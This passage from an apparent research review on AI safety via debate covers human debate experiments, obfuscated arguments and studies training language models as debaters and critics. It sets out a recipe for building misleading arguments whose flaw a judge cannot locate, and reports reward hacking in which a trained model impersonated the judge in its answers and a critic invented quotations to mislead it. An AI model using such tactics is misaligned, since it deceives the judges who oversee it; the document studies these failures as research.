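If a liar wins, we know that the lie can fool that judge, but we learn less if the honest debater wins, because a more practised liar might have found a better lie. Organisers can train their debaters and keep the ones who win most, but they can't rule out a strategy that nobody has tried. People may also argue worse for a lie than for the truth, because they dislike lying or rarely practise it, which would make honesty look stronger than it is. In all the debates below, the organisers gave one side the right answer and the other a wrong one, so none shows what happens when both debaters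 give the same answer.

### A puppy and a silent judge

In the simplest of OpenAI's informal debates, two people look at a photo of a cat or a dog, draw rectangles on it, and say what each one contains. The judge sees the rectangles but not the photo. At the end, each debater reveals a single pixel, which is the only information in the debate that is guaranteed to be true.

The photo in the published example shows a puppy. Red says it is a puppy and marks a long, floppy ear. Blue marks part of the same ear and calls it a cat's pointy ear. Red replies that part of the head would then have to be where there is only brick. Blue says the ear is sticking out from behind the bricks. Red marks the place where the edge of the bricks would have to show and says it is all one colour. Blue resigns. Each of Blue's lies implied something about a smaller piece of the photo, until the piece was small enough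 to check.

Honest players won most of these games, but the organisers didn't trust the result. For example, a judge could catch a human liar by asking both players to name as many details as possible in 15 seconds, but an AI liar might be able to invent details that fast.

They also tried debates between experts in theoretical computer science, with a layperson as judge. One question was whether the complexity classes P and BPP are probably equal, which is roughly the question of whether flipping coins lets a computer solve more problems quickly. The judge said very little during the debate because the organisers wanted a transcript free of clues such as tone of voice. Despite being in the room throughout, the judge picked the liar, having misunderstood the question. The honest debater never learned of the misunderstanding and so didn't correct it. In the next debate, the organisers let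 the judge comment and ask questions at any point.

### The quantum debate, in full and pruned

The next question was how fast a quantum computer can solve *satisfiability*, the problem of deciding whether any setting of a circuit's N inputs makes its output true. Red, the liar, said about N² steps are enough. Blue said the number of steps almost certainly grows exponentially. Each debater could quote one sentence from Wikipedia, which had to be genuine, and could lie in every other statement. The organisers set a limit of 3,000 words and later published the full transcript and a pruned version with only the line of argument that decided the debate.

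The full debate wanders between topics. The judge asks what the terms mean. Blue cites a proof that quantum computers give only a modest speed-up when they can't use the circuit's internal structure, and Red denies it. They agree to examine Red's algorithm instead. It starts with every input at zero, gradually shifts the inputs towards other settings, and repeatedly checks that they are either still all zero or a solution. Blue objects to the checking step, then realises he has misread it and concedes. A long exchange follows about whether everyday intuition applies to quantum physics. The judge asks what the state looks like halfway through, and Blue admits he hasn't worked through the calculation.

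Blue then objects that the algorithm moves towards the solution far too slowly. Red says the progress compounds. Blue asks for the exact operation, and Red replies first that it can vary from step to step, then that it is too big to write down. Blue reaches the decisive point only after the judge says that much of this is over their head and asks for a piece of evidence or a simple claim that could settle the matter.

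In quantum mechanics every possible state has an *amplitude*, and squaring it gives the state's probability. The probabilities must add up to 1, which is the fact that Blue quotes from Wikipedia. Suppose that the only solution is all ones, with a small amplitude α, so that all zeros has amplitude $\sqrt{1-\alpha^2}$. Red has said that each step takes $\alpha\epsilon/n$ from the amplitude of the zeros and adds it to the ones. The probabilities then add up to

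$$\alpha^2\left(1+\tfrac{\epsilon}{n}\right)^2 + \left(\sqrt{1-\alpha^2} - \tfrac{\alpha\epsilon}{n}\right)^2,$$

which in general isn't 1. If α and ε/n are both 0.1, the total is 0.98. Red replies that a measurement after each step puts this right. Blue answers that the laws of physics must also hold before the measurement, and the debate reaches its word limit.

The pruned transcript is a few hundred words long. It keeps Red's claim, the outline of the algorithm, Blue's objection about speed, the demand for the exact operation, the Wikipedia sentence and the contradiction. It omits the proof about the speed-up, Blue's misreading, the argument about intuition, the missing calculation and the judge's plea for something simple.

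This is the closest thing on record to a written-out near-optimal debate. As the theory predicts, it follows a single line, each statement narrows the dispute, and a layperson has some hope of checking the last claim. But the organisers produced it with hindsight, and they say that neither version should count as real data. Blue didn't foresee the decisive line, as a near-optimal debater would have. Even in the pruned version, Blue writes a plus sign where Red's definition requires a minus, which makes the total 1.02 instead of 0.98. The contradiction still holds, but Red could have used the error to confuse the judge and didn't notice it.

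Everyone who judged this debate picked Blue. By 2022, Irving had concluded that "the human needs to talk" (AXRP podcast, *16 - Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*). He thought this needn't be a separate rule, since a debater who wants to win has a reason to ask for the judge's opinion. Suppose Alice has made several good points and expects to win. If she asks the judge's opinion before the debate ends, she may discover a misunderstanding while she can still correct it, rather than be surprised by the verdict. The host, Daniel Filan, worried that a debater could use the same information to manipulate the judge. Irving answered that he wouldn't feel safe with a malicious debater whose only handicap was a poor understanding of the judge. He wants a game in which honesty wins even when both debaters understand the judge well.

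### Patching the rules

The most sustained attempt to find such a game began at OpenAI in 2019. *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes a cycle of running debates, finding a way to cheat, and adding a rule against it. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need little mathematics but confuse most people. One problem is whether the water level in a glass rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside melts. It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water. The debaters understood the physics well. One defended the right answer honestly, and the other defended a clearly worse one.

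The first judges were online workers, who rushed. More careful judges, who could question the debaters and spent about an hour, still couldn't pick the honest side reliably. Barnes and colleagues therefore stopped looking for small statistical gains and set a target of more than 90% correct verdicts after at most ten minutes of reading, because they thought honesty should have an obvious advantage if the method works. They later screened judges with a short test, accepting people who answered all five reasoning questions correctly but got at least one easy physics problem wrong.

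The follow-up, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (2020), lists the tricks and the rules against them. These are the main ones:

| What the dishonest debater does | Rule against it |
|---|---|
| Ignores questions and steers away from weak points | Debaters state short claims and objections. One disputed claim becomes the subject of the next round, and the last round decides the debate. |
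| Makes claims that are each true but mislead together | Debaters can dispute whether the claims support the answer. |
| Changes what a word means to suit the moment | Cross-examination |
| Keeps raising the same point so that the debate never ends | A debater pays part of its score to choose the next subject. |
| Says 99.99% when the right figure is 98% | The score depends on the probabilities stated, so the rare miss costs more than the exaggeration gains. |

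Making debaters pay to choose the subject relies on their knowledge of where the flaw is. On AXRP in 2021, Barnes explained that the judge can't tell which of two physicists has made the mistake, but the physicists can. An honest debater can afford to pay several times because doing so leads to an error the judge can see, which wins the debate. A dishonest debater who keeps paying to attack a sound argument never finds an error, and so doesn't recover the money.

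One debater could also set the terms of the whole discussion. Dishonest debaters often broke a problem down in a misleading way and then made true statements within that framework, and honest debaters who only attacked the framework tended to do badly. The rules therefore required both debaters to present their own cases at the same time and to attack each other's.

### Cross-examination

Barnes and colleagues discovered the problem with ambiguous words in a debate about an iceberg containing a bubble of air. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. The iceberg does displace more water if "the iceberg" means only the ice, but the overflow follows only if it means the ice and the air together. Whichever step the honest debater attacked, the dishonest debater could defend it by choosing the meaning that made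 it valid, and explaining the switch took more than the 250 characters available.

Barnes first thought of making the debaters write down in advance every claim they might need, but there were far too many claims. Chelsea Voss, whom Christiano consulted, suggested asking a version of the debater that hasn't seen the rest of the debate. This is easy with an AI system because the organisers can save a copy of the debater each time it makes a statement.

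In the iceberg debate, the honest debater asks the saved copy whether "displacement" refers to the ice alone or to the ice and the air. The copy isn't told which part of the argument is under attack. If it says the ice alone, the honest debater attacks the step from there to the overflow. If it says both, the honest debater attacks the claim that the whole thing sinks lower, since the air has escaped. If it gives different answers when asked repeatedly, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. This questioning happens outside the main debate, so the judge reads only the answers that a debater chooses to quote.

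Nobody can save a copy of a person, so Barnes and colleagues devised substitutes. In one, a debater who gets a surprising answer can return to the earlier round, have the opponent settle on a meaning, and replay the debate from there. This requires good faith, because a losing debater could keep going back forever. In another, each debater has a teammate who has seen the debate only up to the statement in question and must answer on the debater's behalf, which gives the debater a reason to leave clear notes about what each statement means.

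Cross-examination may create a new problem for training. A lying debater does best when its answers are consistent with those of its own copies but unpredictable to its opponent, yet the copies and the opponent are all the same model. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where teammates lose unless they make the same move and can't agree on one in secret. A team that always plays rock can be beaten by one that always plays paper, and teammates who pick at random often fail to match. Whatever the strategies, at least one team can gain a lot by changing its own, so the toy game has no equilibrium, or even an ε-equilibrium for small ε. Barnes and colleagues suspect that debate with cross-examination has no equilibrium either, in which case near-optimal play in this report's sense might not exist under these rules.

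Barnes and colleagues also worried about telling the judge to assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest. This assumption does no harm if optimal play is honest. But both debaters may mislead during training, and the researchers feared that the judge's verdicts wouldn't reliably reward the one who misled less.

Near-optimal debaters may agree on a point that one of them knows is wrong, so a concession does not always mean that an objection is right. A liar with a 10% chance of winning should raise any objection that offers a better chance, however weak the objection is. The honest debater should contest it only if doing so offers a better chance of winning than conceding and carrying on.

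### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

No rule in the table deals with obfuscated arguments. Barnes ran into one while playing both sides of a debate about which of two pipes squirts water farther. She was confident that, without friction, both squirt equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also use Bernoulli's principle to argue that one squirts farther. The principle says that, at the same height, pressure is lower where water flows faster. This seemed to imply that one pipe had higher pressure, which would make its water squirt farther. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure that this argument was wrong, but she couldn't say which step was the mistake.

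The judge might have found the perpetual motion argument more convincing and reached the right verdict anyway. But a debate is supposed to end with a single small claim, and Barnes couldn't say which claim that should be.

In this position, the best honest reply is that the conclusion is wrong, so one of the steps must be wrong, but any particular step is probably fine. A liar facing a long but correct argument can say the same thing. A step chosen at random is always right in the correct argument and almost always right in the obfuscated one, so the judge can distinguish them only by checking a large share of the steps.

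Judges can't identify the dishonest debater by the length of the argument, because honest arguments in these debates were also long. Barnes and Christiano started writing out the correct argument for some of the physics problems. Less than half of the way through, they already had about 30 claims, and the largest disagreement over any final claim was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim, which they thought was probably unreasonable.

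They also give a recipe for obfuscation. To defend a false claim F, a debater picks a statement A that has an even chance of being true, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, and if neither debater knows whether A is true, neither knows which. The debater can split each assertion again in a similar way, and after ten rounds only one of the 1,024 assertions is false. In ordinary language, the liar picks a related claim that sounds like something an honest debater would say and that has about an even chance of being true if the liar's answer is wrong.

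It is unclear how often this would work in practice. Barnes and Christiano believed they could construct such an argument for every physics question they had studied. But they hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws, and in the 2021 interview Barnes said they had mostly "eyeballed" the arguments and that other people needn't be convinced. She also thought an expert might sense something wrong, for instance because problems like these usually have a simpler solution based on energy. That instinct is hard to explain to a judge who has never solved such a problem. Theorists later proposed prover-estimator debate as a remedy.

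### What judges get right

The informal debates produced tricks and countermeasures but few numbers. Controlled studies have since measured how often judges pick the right answer. Early results were poor. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that short debates about a written text didn't make judges more accurate, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026).

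Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) ran the main study with human debaters, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. They recruited 19 people at New York University, 12 of them undergraduates from its debate team. The debaters read a science fiction story and argued over a hard question about it. Judges couldn't read the story and saw only the arguments and the short passages the debaters quoted. Judges could ask questions, gave their probabilities after each round, and decided when to stop, losing a few points for each extra round.

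Michael and colleagues found that judges were right in 84% of 154 debates, compared with 74% of 96 sessions of *consultancy*, in which the judge talks to a single expert who has to defend a wrong answer half the time. The difference is only just statistically significant, and the two sets of data don't match perfectly because the team added consultancy partway through the study. Human consultants who defended a wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time.

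The mistakes show how far the debates were from optimal play. In 46% of the debates with a wrong verdict, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, and in a third the judge had ended the debate too early. Once, an honest debater lied on purpose, thinking it would help. Better honest play would presumably have prevented some of these errors, but more skilled dishonest debaters might have caused others. Michael and colleagues accept that there may be strong dishonest strategies at equilibrium that their debaters didn't find or gave up on too soon.

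More recent studies keep the human judges but use AI debaters. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) collected 519 judgements of debates between two weaker models, and the judges were less accurate than when stronger models debated. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka et al., 2025) had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19. Half of them trusted mainstream science on the subject and half were sceptical. The judges could question the debaters. Across 448 debates, their accuracy rose from 63.2% before debate to 70.1% after it, while across 448 consultancies it fell slightly, to 60.0%. Debate's advantage over consultancy was 15 percentage points for the mainstream judges but only about 5 for the sceptics, and the sceptics' result could be due to chance.

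Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people for five experimental conditions and chose scientific topics on which about half the participants started with a false belief. In the basic debate condition, judges read a finished debate and couldn't ask questions. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. The improvement was significant, but with about a hundred judges per condition, 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing. Combining several judges' verdicts in a confidence-weighted vote raised accuracy to 65.3%. Letting judges discuss the debate made no difference.

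With these figures, the earlier bound ε/δ on the share of wrong answers gives a rough estimate of how honest near-optimal debaters would have to be. A wrong answer beats a right one only when the judge errs, so δ is the judge's accuracy minus 50%.

| Debaters | Debates or judges | Judge's accuracy | Accuracy after consultancy | Most wrong answers at ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | 154 debates | 84% | 74% | 3% |
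| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | 87 debates | 78% | 80% | 4% |
| GPT-4o (Rahman and colleagues) | 448 debates | 70% | 60% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Carro and colleagues) | about 100 judges | 58% | 49% | 13% |

At ε = 0.05 the limits are five times as high, and in the last row the debaters could be wrong on about two thirds of the questions. All the limits are probably too low, because they use the average loss from a wrong answer. A debater that has learned where judges are weak would give wrong answers mainly there, where it loses less. And if better lies exist than these debaters found, δ is smaller everywhere.

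In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) measured how much a debater can gain from style alone. They had AI models write debates about detective stories, then rewrote one side's arguments to be longer, use more jargon, contain logical flaws, or build on an early impression. Among 369 judges, the rewriting moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether or not that side was accusing the real culprit. A shift that large would eliminate the judges' advantage over guessing in Carro and colleagues' study.

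The test was hard for debate in two ways. Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had changed the verdict of at least one of six AI judges. They also left the other side's statements unchanged, so no opponent could tell the judge that the jargon was empty or the logic was bad.

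## Debates played by trained AI systems

Human debaters are probably far from optimal play, and nobody can measure how far. With AI debaters, researchers can search for better moves, train on the judge's verdicts, and check whether further optimisation still raises the win rate. AI debaters have probably come closest to optimal play in a game that doesn't use language.

### Six pixels

In 2018, Irving and colleagues ran debates about images of handwritten digits. Only the debaters see the whole image. One names the right digit, the other names a wrong one, and they take turns revealing single inked pixels until the judge has seen six (or four, in a harder version). The judge is a small neural network trained beforehand to recognise digits from a few random inked pixels, and it stays fixed during the games. The winner is the debater whose digit the judge rates as more likely.

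An untrained search program chose each debater's moves. For each move, it played ahead 10,000 times, used the judge to evaluate each outcome, and tried pixels more often if they had done well. A typical digit has about 150 inked pixels, which allows roughly ten trillion six-pixel games, so the search couldn't cover them all. It still seems to have been thorough enough, because averaging three searches for each lie, to reduce the effect of luck, changed the six-pixel result by only about one percentage point.

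| Pixels | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest wins, lie fixed in advance | Honest wins, lie can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |

In the third column, the honest debater had to beat all nine possible lies about an image, each in a separate game. In the last column, the liar doesn't name a digit and wins whenever the judge's best guess is wrong. It can start by arguing for a 3 and switch to an 8 once the honest debater's pixels have ruled out a 3. With four pixels, this freedom lowers the honest debater's win rate by about 25 percentage points.

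With six pixels, debate cut the error rate from 41% to 11%, but it also changed which errors occurred. When the judge saw random pixels, its mistakes were spread over many pairs of digits. The lies that survived debate were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. The strokes of a 5 largely fit inside an 8, and those of a 4 inside a 9. The rules don't let the honest debater refute a false 8 by showing a blank pixel where an 8 would have ink, so more search wouldn't have found a refutation.

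Later experiments with language models are further from optimal play. The digit search could query the judge thousands of times about the image being debated, and it never had more than a few hundred moves to compare. A language model can write more paragraphs than any search could compare, and it usually has to rely on what persuaded the judge on other questions. The digit experiment is therefore good evidence about near-optimal play in a small game, but it provides no evidence that training would find such play.

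### Forgetting how to refute lies

Training could also reach honest play and then leave it, in the cycle of forgetting that Irving and colleagues feared. Suppose Bob can refute 90% of Alice's lies. A lie then wins 10% of the time, compared with 50% for the truth, so training makes lying rare. Once only one debate in 10,000 contains a lie, Bob sees a lie about once every 20 training steps, if each step uses 500 debates. The other steps adjust his network for other purposes, and his skill at refuting lies may fade. If he refutes fewer than half of them, lying beats honesty and Alice starts lying again. Bob then gets plenty of practice, his skill returns, and the cycle repeats.

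The win record doesn't show the loss of skill, so developers would have to test for it directly, for example by having the current Bob debate an earlier version of Alice that still lied.

### Doing well against every past opponent

One remedy is to train each debater to do well against everything its opponent has done so far, rather than only against the latest version. Game theorists measure this with *regret*, which is how much more a player would have won by using the best single strategy all along. If Alice plays $x_t$ and Bob plays $y_t$ in debate $t$, her average regret after $T$ debates is

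$$\frac{1}{T}\left(\max_x \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_1(x, y_t) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_1(x_t, y_t)\right).$$

Low regret leads to near-optimal play. Suppose Alice wins a share $w$ of the debates and neither player's average regret exceeds $\varepsilon$. Then Alice has no strategy that wins more than $w + \varepsilon$ against Bob's average play, and Bob has no strategy that holds her average play below $w - \varepsilon$. If both play their averages, neither can gain more than $2\varepsilon$ by changing strategy, so the averages form a $2\varepsilon$-equilibrium.

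To play an average strategy, a debater picks one of its past versions at random for each debate. The guarantee doesn't cover the latest version. In rock-paper-scissors, two learners can cycle through the three moves forever, even though each plays every move a third of the time in the long run. Debaters in the cycle of forgetting might do the same. Their average could be close to equilibrium while the version a developer deploys is one that lies.

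Keeping regret low is hard when a move can be any paragraph. In *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) assume that each debater can call on an "oracle" that finds the best reply to everything the opponent has said so far. Always using that reply isn't enough, because an opponent can anticipate it. With $N$ possible statements, total regret can then be as high as about $\sqrt{N}$. If the debater adds random noise to the scores before picking the best reply, average regret after $T$ debates falls to about $\sqrt{\ln N / T}$. For statements of 100 words from a vocabulary of 10,000, $N$ is $10^{400}$ and $\sqrt{N}$ is $10^{200}$, but $\ln N$ is only about 920. Ignoring constants, around nine million debates would bring average regret down to 0.01. Nobody has such an oracle, and a language model is at best a rough substitute.

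Chen and colleagues tested the idea with GPT-3.5 as the two debaters and the judge, using 100 of the easier questions from QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long texts. They gave one debater the right answer and the other a tempting wrong one, and hid the text from the judge. After each of up to five rounds, the judge stated how likely each answer was. In one condition, each debater saw these probabilities with random noise added. In another, the debaters chose their words with some randomness instead of always taking the most likely next word. With both kinds of noise together, the judge chose the right answer more often than with neither (p = 0.045, one-tailed).

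This is weak support for the theory. The study tested three kinds of noise, so one p-value just under 0.05 could easily be due to chance. It also didn't train the debaters, and it ran only five rounds of one debate, while the theory calls for millions of repetitions.

### Stronger debaters and more accurate judges

Most early experiments with language models tested whether the judge finds the truth more often as the debaters get better at winning. Anthropic's *Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* reported training debaters based on Claude 2 with reinforcement learning and training the judge alongside them. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and kept the one that a second model rated most persuasive, without training any debaters. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*,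 Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, on debates against itself. The model wrote two speeches for each turn, and training favoured the one that left the judge more confident in the model's side at the end of the debate.

All three used QuALITY questions with two possible answers and hid the text from the judge:

| Study | Judge | Accuracy with debate | Accuracy without debate |
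|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 2, after training | 77.7% | 67.0% with no arguments |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 76% | 54% with a consultant, 48% with no arguments |
| Khan and colleagues | People | 88% | 78% with a consultant, 60% with no arguments |
| Arnesen and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo, fine-tuned on human verdicts | 77% | 68% with a consultant |

The most encouraging result comes from Khan and colleagues' tournament among 20 debaters. Debaters were more persuasive when they argued for the right answer, and this advantage was larger for the more persuasive debaters. By contrast, judges became less accurate as consultants grew more persuasive. This is what the 2018 claim about lying would predict. But picking the best of 16 arguments can only find arguments that the model already makes fairly often, so it would probably have missed a rare but very effective lie.

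The results from trained debaters give weaker support. The judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% during Anthropic's training, but stronger debaters didn't clearly improve the accuracy of any given judge, so most of the gain presumably came from training the judge. The debaters also never saw each other's arguments, so they couldn't rebut each other.

Arnesen and colleagues found that better debaters helped. After self-play training, their model won 82.5% of its debates against the version from before that training, and the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate when it judged the trained model. But refutation seems to have contributed little. The judge was right 75% of the time when it read speeches by two consultants who hadn't seen each other's, almost as often as after a debate. One-turn debates, which leave no room for replies, worked as well as two-turn debates.

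The debaters learned to quote more. The fully trained model's speeches contained 96% more quoted words than before, which helps a judge who can't read the story. The debaters were still far from optimal play. In one published transcript, the trained model gets stuck mid-quotation and repeats "It's not big, but" dozens of times.

These results may depend on the judge being unable to see the text. According to Arnesen and colleagues, a 2024 study by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind also found that better debaters helped on reading comprehension, but couldn't reproduce the effect on other tasks. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with consultancy on code, logic and mathematics, and found that debate did better only if the judge was above some threshold of ability.

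In all of these studies, the researchers assigned the sides, so the results can't show how debaters behave when both give the same answer. They also can't show whether training leads debaters to choose true answers, because a debater that must defend a wrong answer can only learn to defend it better.

### Training the answer itself

By 2026, language models were good enough for researchers to let a debater choose its own answer and to train how it chooses. But two copies of the same model often propose the same answer, which leaves them little to argue about. Most of the new experiments avoid this by having one debater propose an answer and the other criticise it.

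Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these experiments at Google DeepMind, reported in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, where an AI judge's verdicts provide the reward. It tends to go wrong because the model learns to fool the judge, and at some point its accuracy falls while its reward keeps rising. They tested whether an opponent would prevent this.

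In their game, Alice solves a mathematics problem, Bob criticises her solution, and the judge decides whether her final answer is right. The judge votes eight times. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob gets the rest. One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class plays both Alice and Bob. The judge is the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stays fixed and solves about 67% of the problems by itself. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure accuracy.

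Accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% with the judge alone and then declined, whereas with Bob it reached 74.7% and stayed there. Training directly on the right answers gave 77.3%, so adding Bob closed about 45% of the gap between that and the judge alone. The peaks differ only slightly, but avoiding the decline matters a lot in practice, because nobody would know when to stop training on questions without known answers.

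When Alice trained without Bob, she learned to insert comments into her solutions that impersonated the judge or an opponent. About 90% of her solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written reasoning shrank from 3,000 words to 500, and the judge began to accept claims that Alice hadn't justified. When Alice trained with Bob, she didn't learn these tricks, although she still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

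Bob's own behaviour was less reassuring. Early in training he often conceded that Alice was right, but later he rarely did. He learned to point out steps she had skipped, which was useful, but also to quibble about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. He learned the same behaviour even in the runs where his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions and never mislead the judge.

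This is because Bob earns almost nothing if he agrees that Alice is right, so he does better to attack every solution. Although the game is zero-sum, his best play against a correct solution is to mislead, which Irving and colleagues had wanted to avoid. In their 2018 game, two debaters who both give the right answer each win half the time, so neither has to lie.

In a blog post of the same name about the experiment, Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that Bob may lie, because developers would keep only Alice's first answer. This works only if Bob's lies don't persuade the judge when Alice is right. In early runs, Bob's critiques grew longer, he won almost every debate, and accuracy collapsed. The researchers had to limit his critiques to between 50 and 150 words, which may also prevent him from explaining a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will teach players to fool the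 judge unless the rules restrict them. Carro and colleagues mention another 2026 experiment in which accuracy in mathematics rose even though the debaters learned to exploit the judge.

Bob behaved worse with a weaker judge, which couldn't reason before answering and had to keep its response under 50 words. He invented quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem. Letting Alice reply raised accuracy close to the level that the normal judge had reached without a rebuttal, although her rebuttals relied on capital letters and accusations as well as mathematics.

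### Whether this training found an equilibrium

Alice and Bob share one network and change together, so their win rate might stay steady even while both are still changing. Kenton and colleagues therefore tested each debater against versions of its opponent from 5% of the training run earlier and 5% later. Bob's progress faded after about 25% of training and Alice's after about 40%. After that, neither consistently beat the other's neighbouring versions, and there was no clear sign of cycling.

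This is some evidence for what Buhl and colleagues call a local equilibrium. It is a weak test of the cycle of forgetting, because this Bob attacks every solution and so is always practising. A check against close neighbours also can't rule out a very different strategy that would do much better. The early runs had already shown one such strategy, writing much longer critiques, and only the word limit kept Bob from using it.

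The plateau may depend more on the judge than on the debaters. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained Bob on the known answers. He learned to judge solutions reasonably well when they rewarded him for saying whether a solution was right, but improved only slowly when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the right verdict. So Bob can recognise many errors that he can't get this judge to accept. On those problems, the gap δ from the earlier bound, between the payoffs of right and wrong answers, is small, and near-optimal debaters could keep getting them wrong.

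Another experiment bears on whether right answers are an attractor. The researchers instructed Alice to give wrong answers and then trained her as usual. Her accuracy started much lower but recovered to about the same peak as before. It also recovered without Bob, the critic, so the judge's verdicts were enough to restore it. Bob's main contribution was to stop the later decline. An instruction is also easy to unlearn, and Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test. In an experiment by Brown, Kirch and colleagues, debaters who could name, change and share answers also moved from wrong answers back towards right ones during training.

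Kenton and colleagues also ran a small test that resembles a debate in which both debaters share an answer. They showed the judge two of the model's solutions to the same problem, with no argument, and rewarded whichever it preferred. The model learned to fool the judge even faster than when it was judged on one solution at a time, because the judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness. If a model solves 70% of problems, two attempts at the same problem will both be right at least 49% of the time. The judge still has to choose one of them, so it rewards presentation. Two debaters who share an answer would face the same incentive unless the judge's instructions give them something better to compete on.

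Tricks that work on the judge may also be easier to learn than mathematics. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the problems, the model trained on right answers did much worse on new problems, while the model trained on the judge's verdicts lost less of its reward. The researchers suggest that a model can exploit a weakness in the judge on almost any question, while a mathematical skill helps only on some. If so, models will tend to learn the judge's general weaknesses before they learn the best arguments on particular questions.

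### Searching through written arguments

In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026), Arcadia Alignment applied a search similar to the digit search to debates in language. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution, and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model judges every possible debate in the resulting tree. The researchers can then calculate what happens if the solver picks its best solution out of $n$, knowing that the critic will pick its best critique out of $m$. Each question takes about 52,500 calls to the model and costs around $500, so the main experiments cover only 28 questions in programming, visual puzzles and formal proof.

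On the programming questions, a solver with no critic won more often but was right less often as $n$ rose to 20. Adding a critic reversed this, but whether the critic picked its best critique or a random one made no significant difference. On the face of it, this is bad news for debate as a game, because most of the benefit came from having any critic at all rather than one that plays well.

Kenton and colleagues report the opposite from preliminary runs, in which using a fixed critic instead of training Bob alongside Alice worked no better than having no critic. The two findings may be compatible, because a solver that trains against the same critic for thousands of debates has more chance to learn the critic's habits than one that picks the best of 20 attempts. Arcadia Alignment also suggests that a better critic might matter only once the solver has learned to exploit a weaker one.

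In one of their examples, a critique with a wrong calculation convinces the judge that a program is incorrect. The program relies on a formula for how long a random walk takes to visit every point of a star-shaped network. For a star with two short arms, the formula gives 6 steps. A weak critique's calculation also gives 6, so it shows no error, and the judge gives the program a 59% chance of being correct. A strong critique's calculation gives 4, the critique concludes that the formula is wrong, and the judge's estimate falls to zero. The correct figure is 5, because the walk takes one step to reach the first tip and then four more on average to reach the other. The strong critique was right that the formula fails, but its own calculation was also wrong, and that version of the game had no rebuttal that could point this out.

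### An attempt at prover-estimator debate

Prover-estimator debate has the strongest guarantees of any debate game for debaters with limited computing power. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) made what they describe as the first attempt to train language models to play it. Both agents started as copies of Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model. The task was again QuALITY, and each debate began with the claim that a particular answer was correct. The agents then worked down through subclaims, as in the theoretical game, until an "oracle" decided whether the last one was true. The oracle was a larger commercial model, either GPT-5 mini or Gemini Flash 2.0, and its verdict was the majority vote of several answers.

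The estimator learned from the oracle's labels. If it gave probability $p$ to a subclaim with true value $y$ (1 or 0), its penalty was $(y-p)^2$, the Brier score. The prover was rewarded for finding subclaims that the estimator had misjudged and for breakdowns that led to correct answers. Training lasted up to 100 rounds, with updates to the estimator in every round and to the prover in every fifth. The prover received a penalty if it moved too far from the original model.

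Neither agent learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its Brier score fluctuated without steadily improving. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour hardly changed from that of the original model. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better, with rewards close to zero. The 8-billion-parameter version took four days to complete 120 rounds.

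A transcript from the 3-billion version suggests what was going wrong. The prover's first subclaim doesn't represent the main claim, and its second has little to do with the first. Although the estimator can read the story, it answers close to 0.5 every time. That is sensible if it can't tell true subclaims from false ones, because the penalty is then always about 0.25 and it never risks a larger one.

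Guan and Hou diagnose an "incentive–optimization mismatch", meaning that a game can have a good equilibrium that training doesn't find. They trace this to several problems that made each other worse. Incoherent subclaims made the oracle's labels unreliable, which made it harder for the estimator to learn and so left the prover without a useful signal. They say the result doesn't refute prover-estimator debate, but they call the failure structural rather than a matter of scale.

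Their evidence doesn't fully support the second claim. Their abstract describes agents that "converge to degenerate strategies", but the prover barely changed, with only about 20 updates in the main run, so it didn't converge to anything. A reward near zero is also hard to interpret, because a prover that gets reward from the estimator's mistakes should get little when the estimator makes few.

The experiment provides little evidence about the theoretical game because it used a modified version. In the theoretical protocol, Bob loses exactly what Alice earns, and he can gain by biasing his estimates. In Guan and Hou's version, the estimator only tries to match the oracle and the prover has a separate reward, so the game isn't zero-sum and the theorem doesn't apply. The theorem also requires stable arguments, and subclaims unrelated to the main claim can't form a stable argument.

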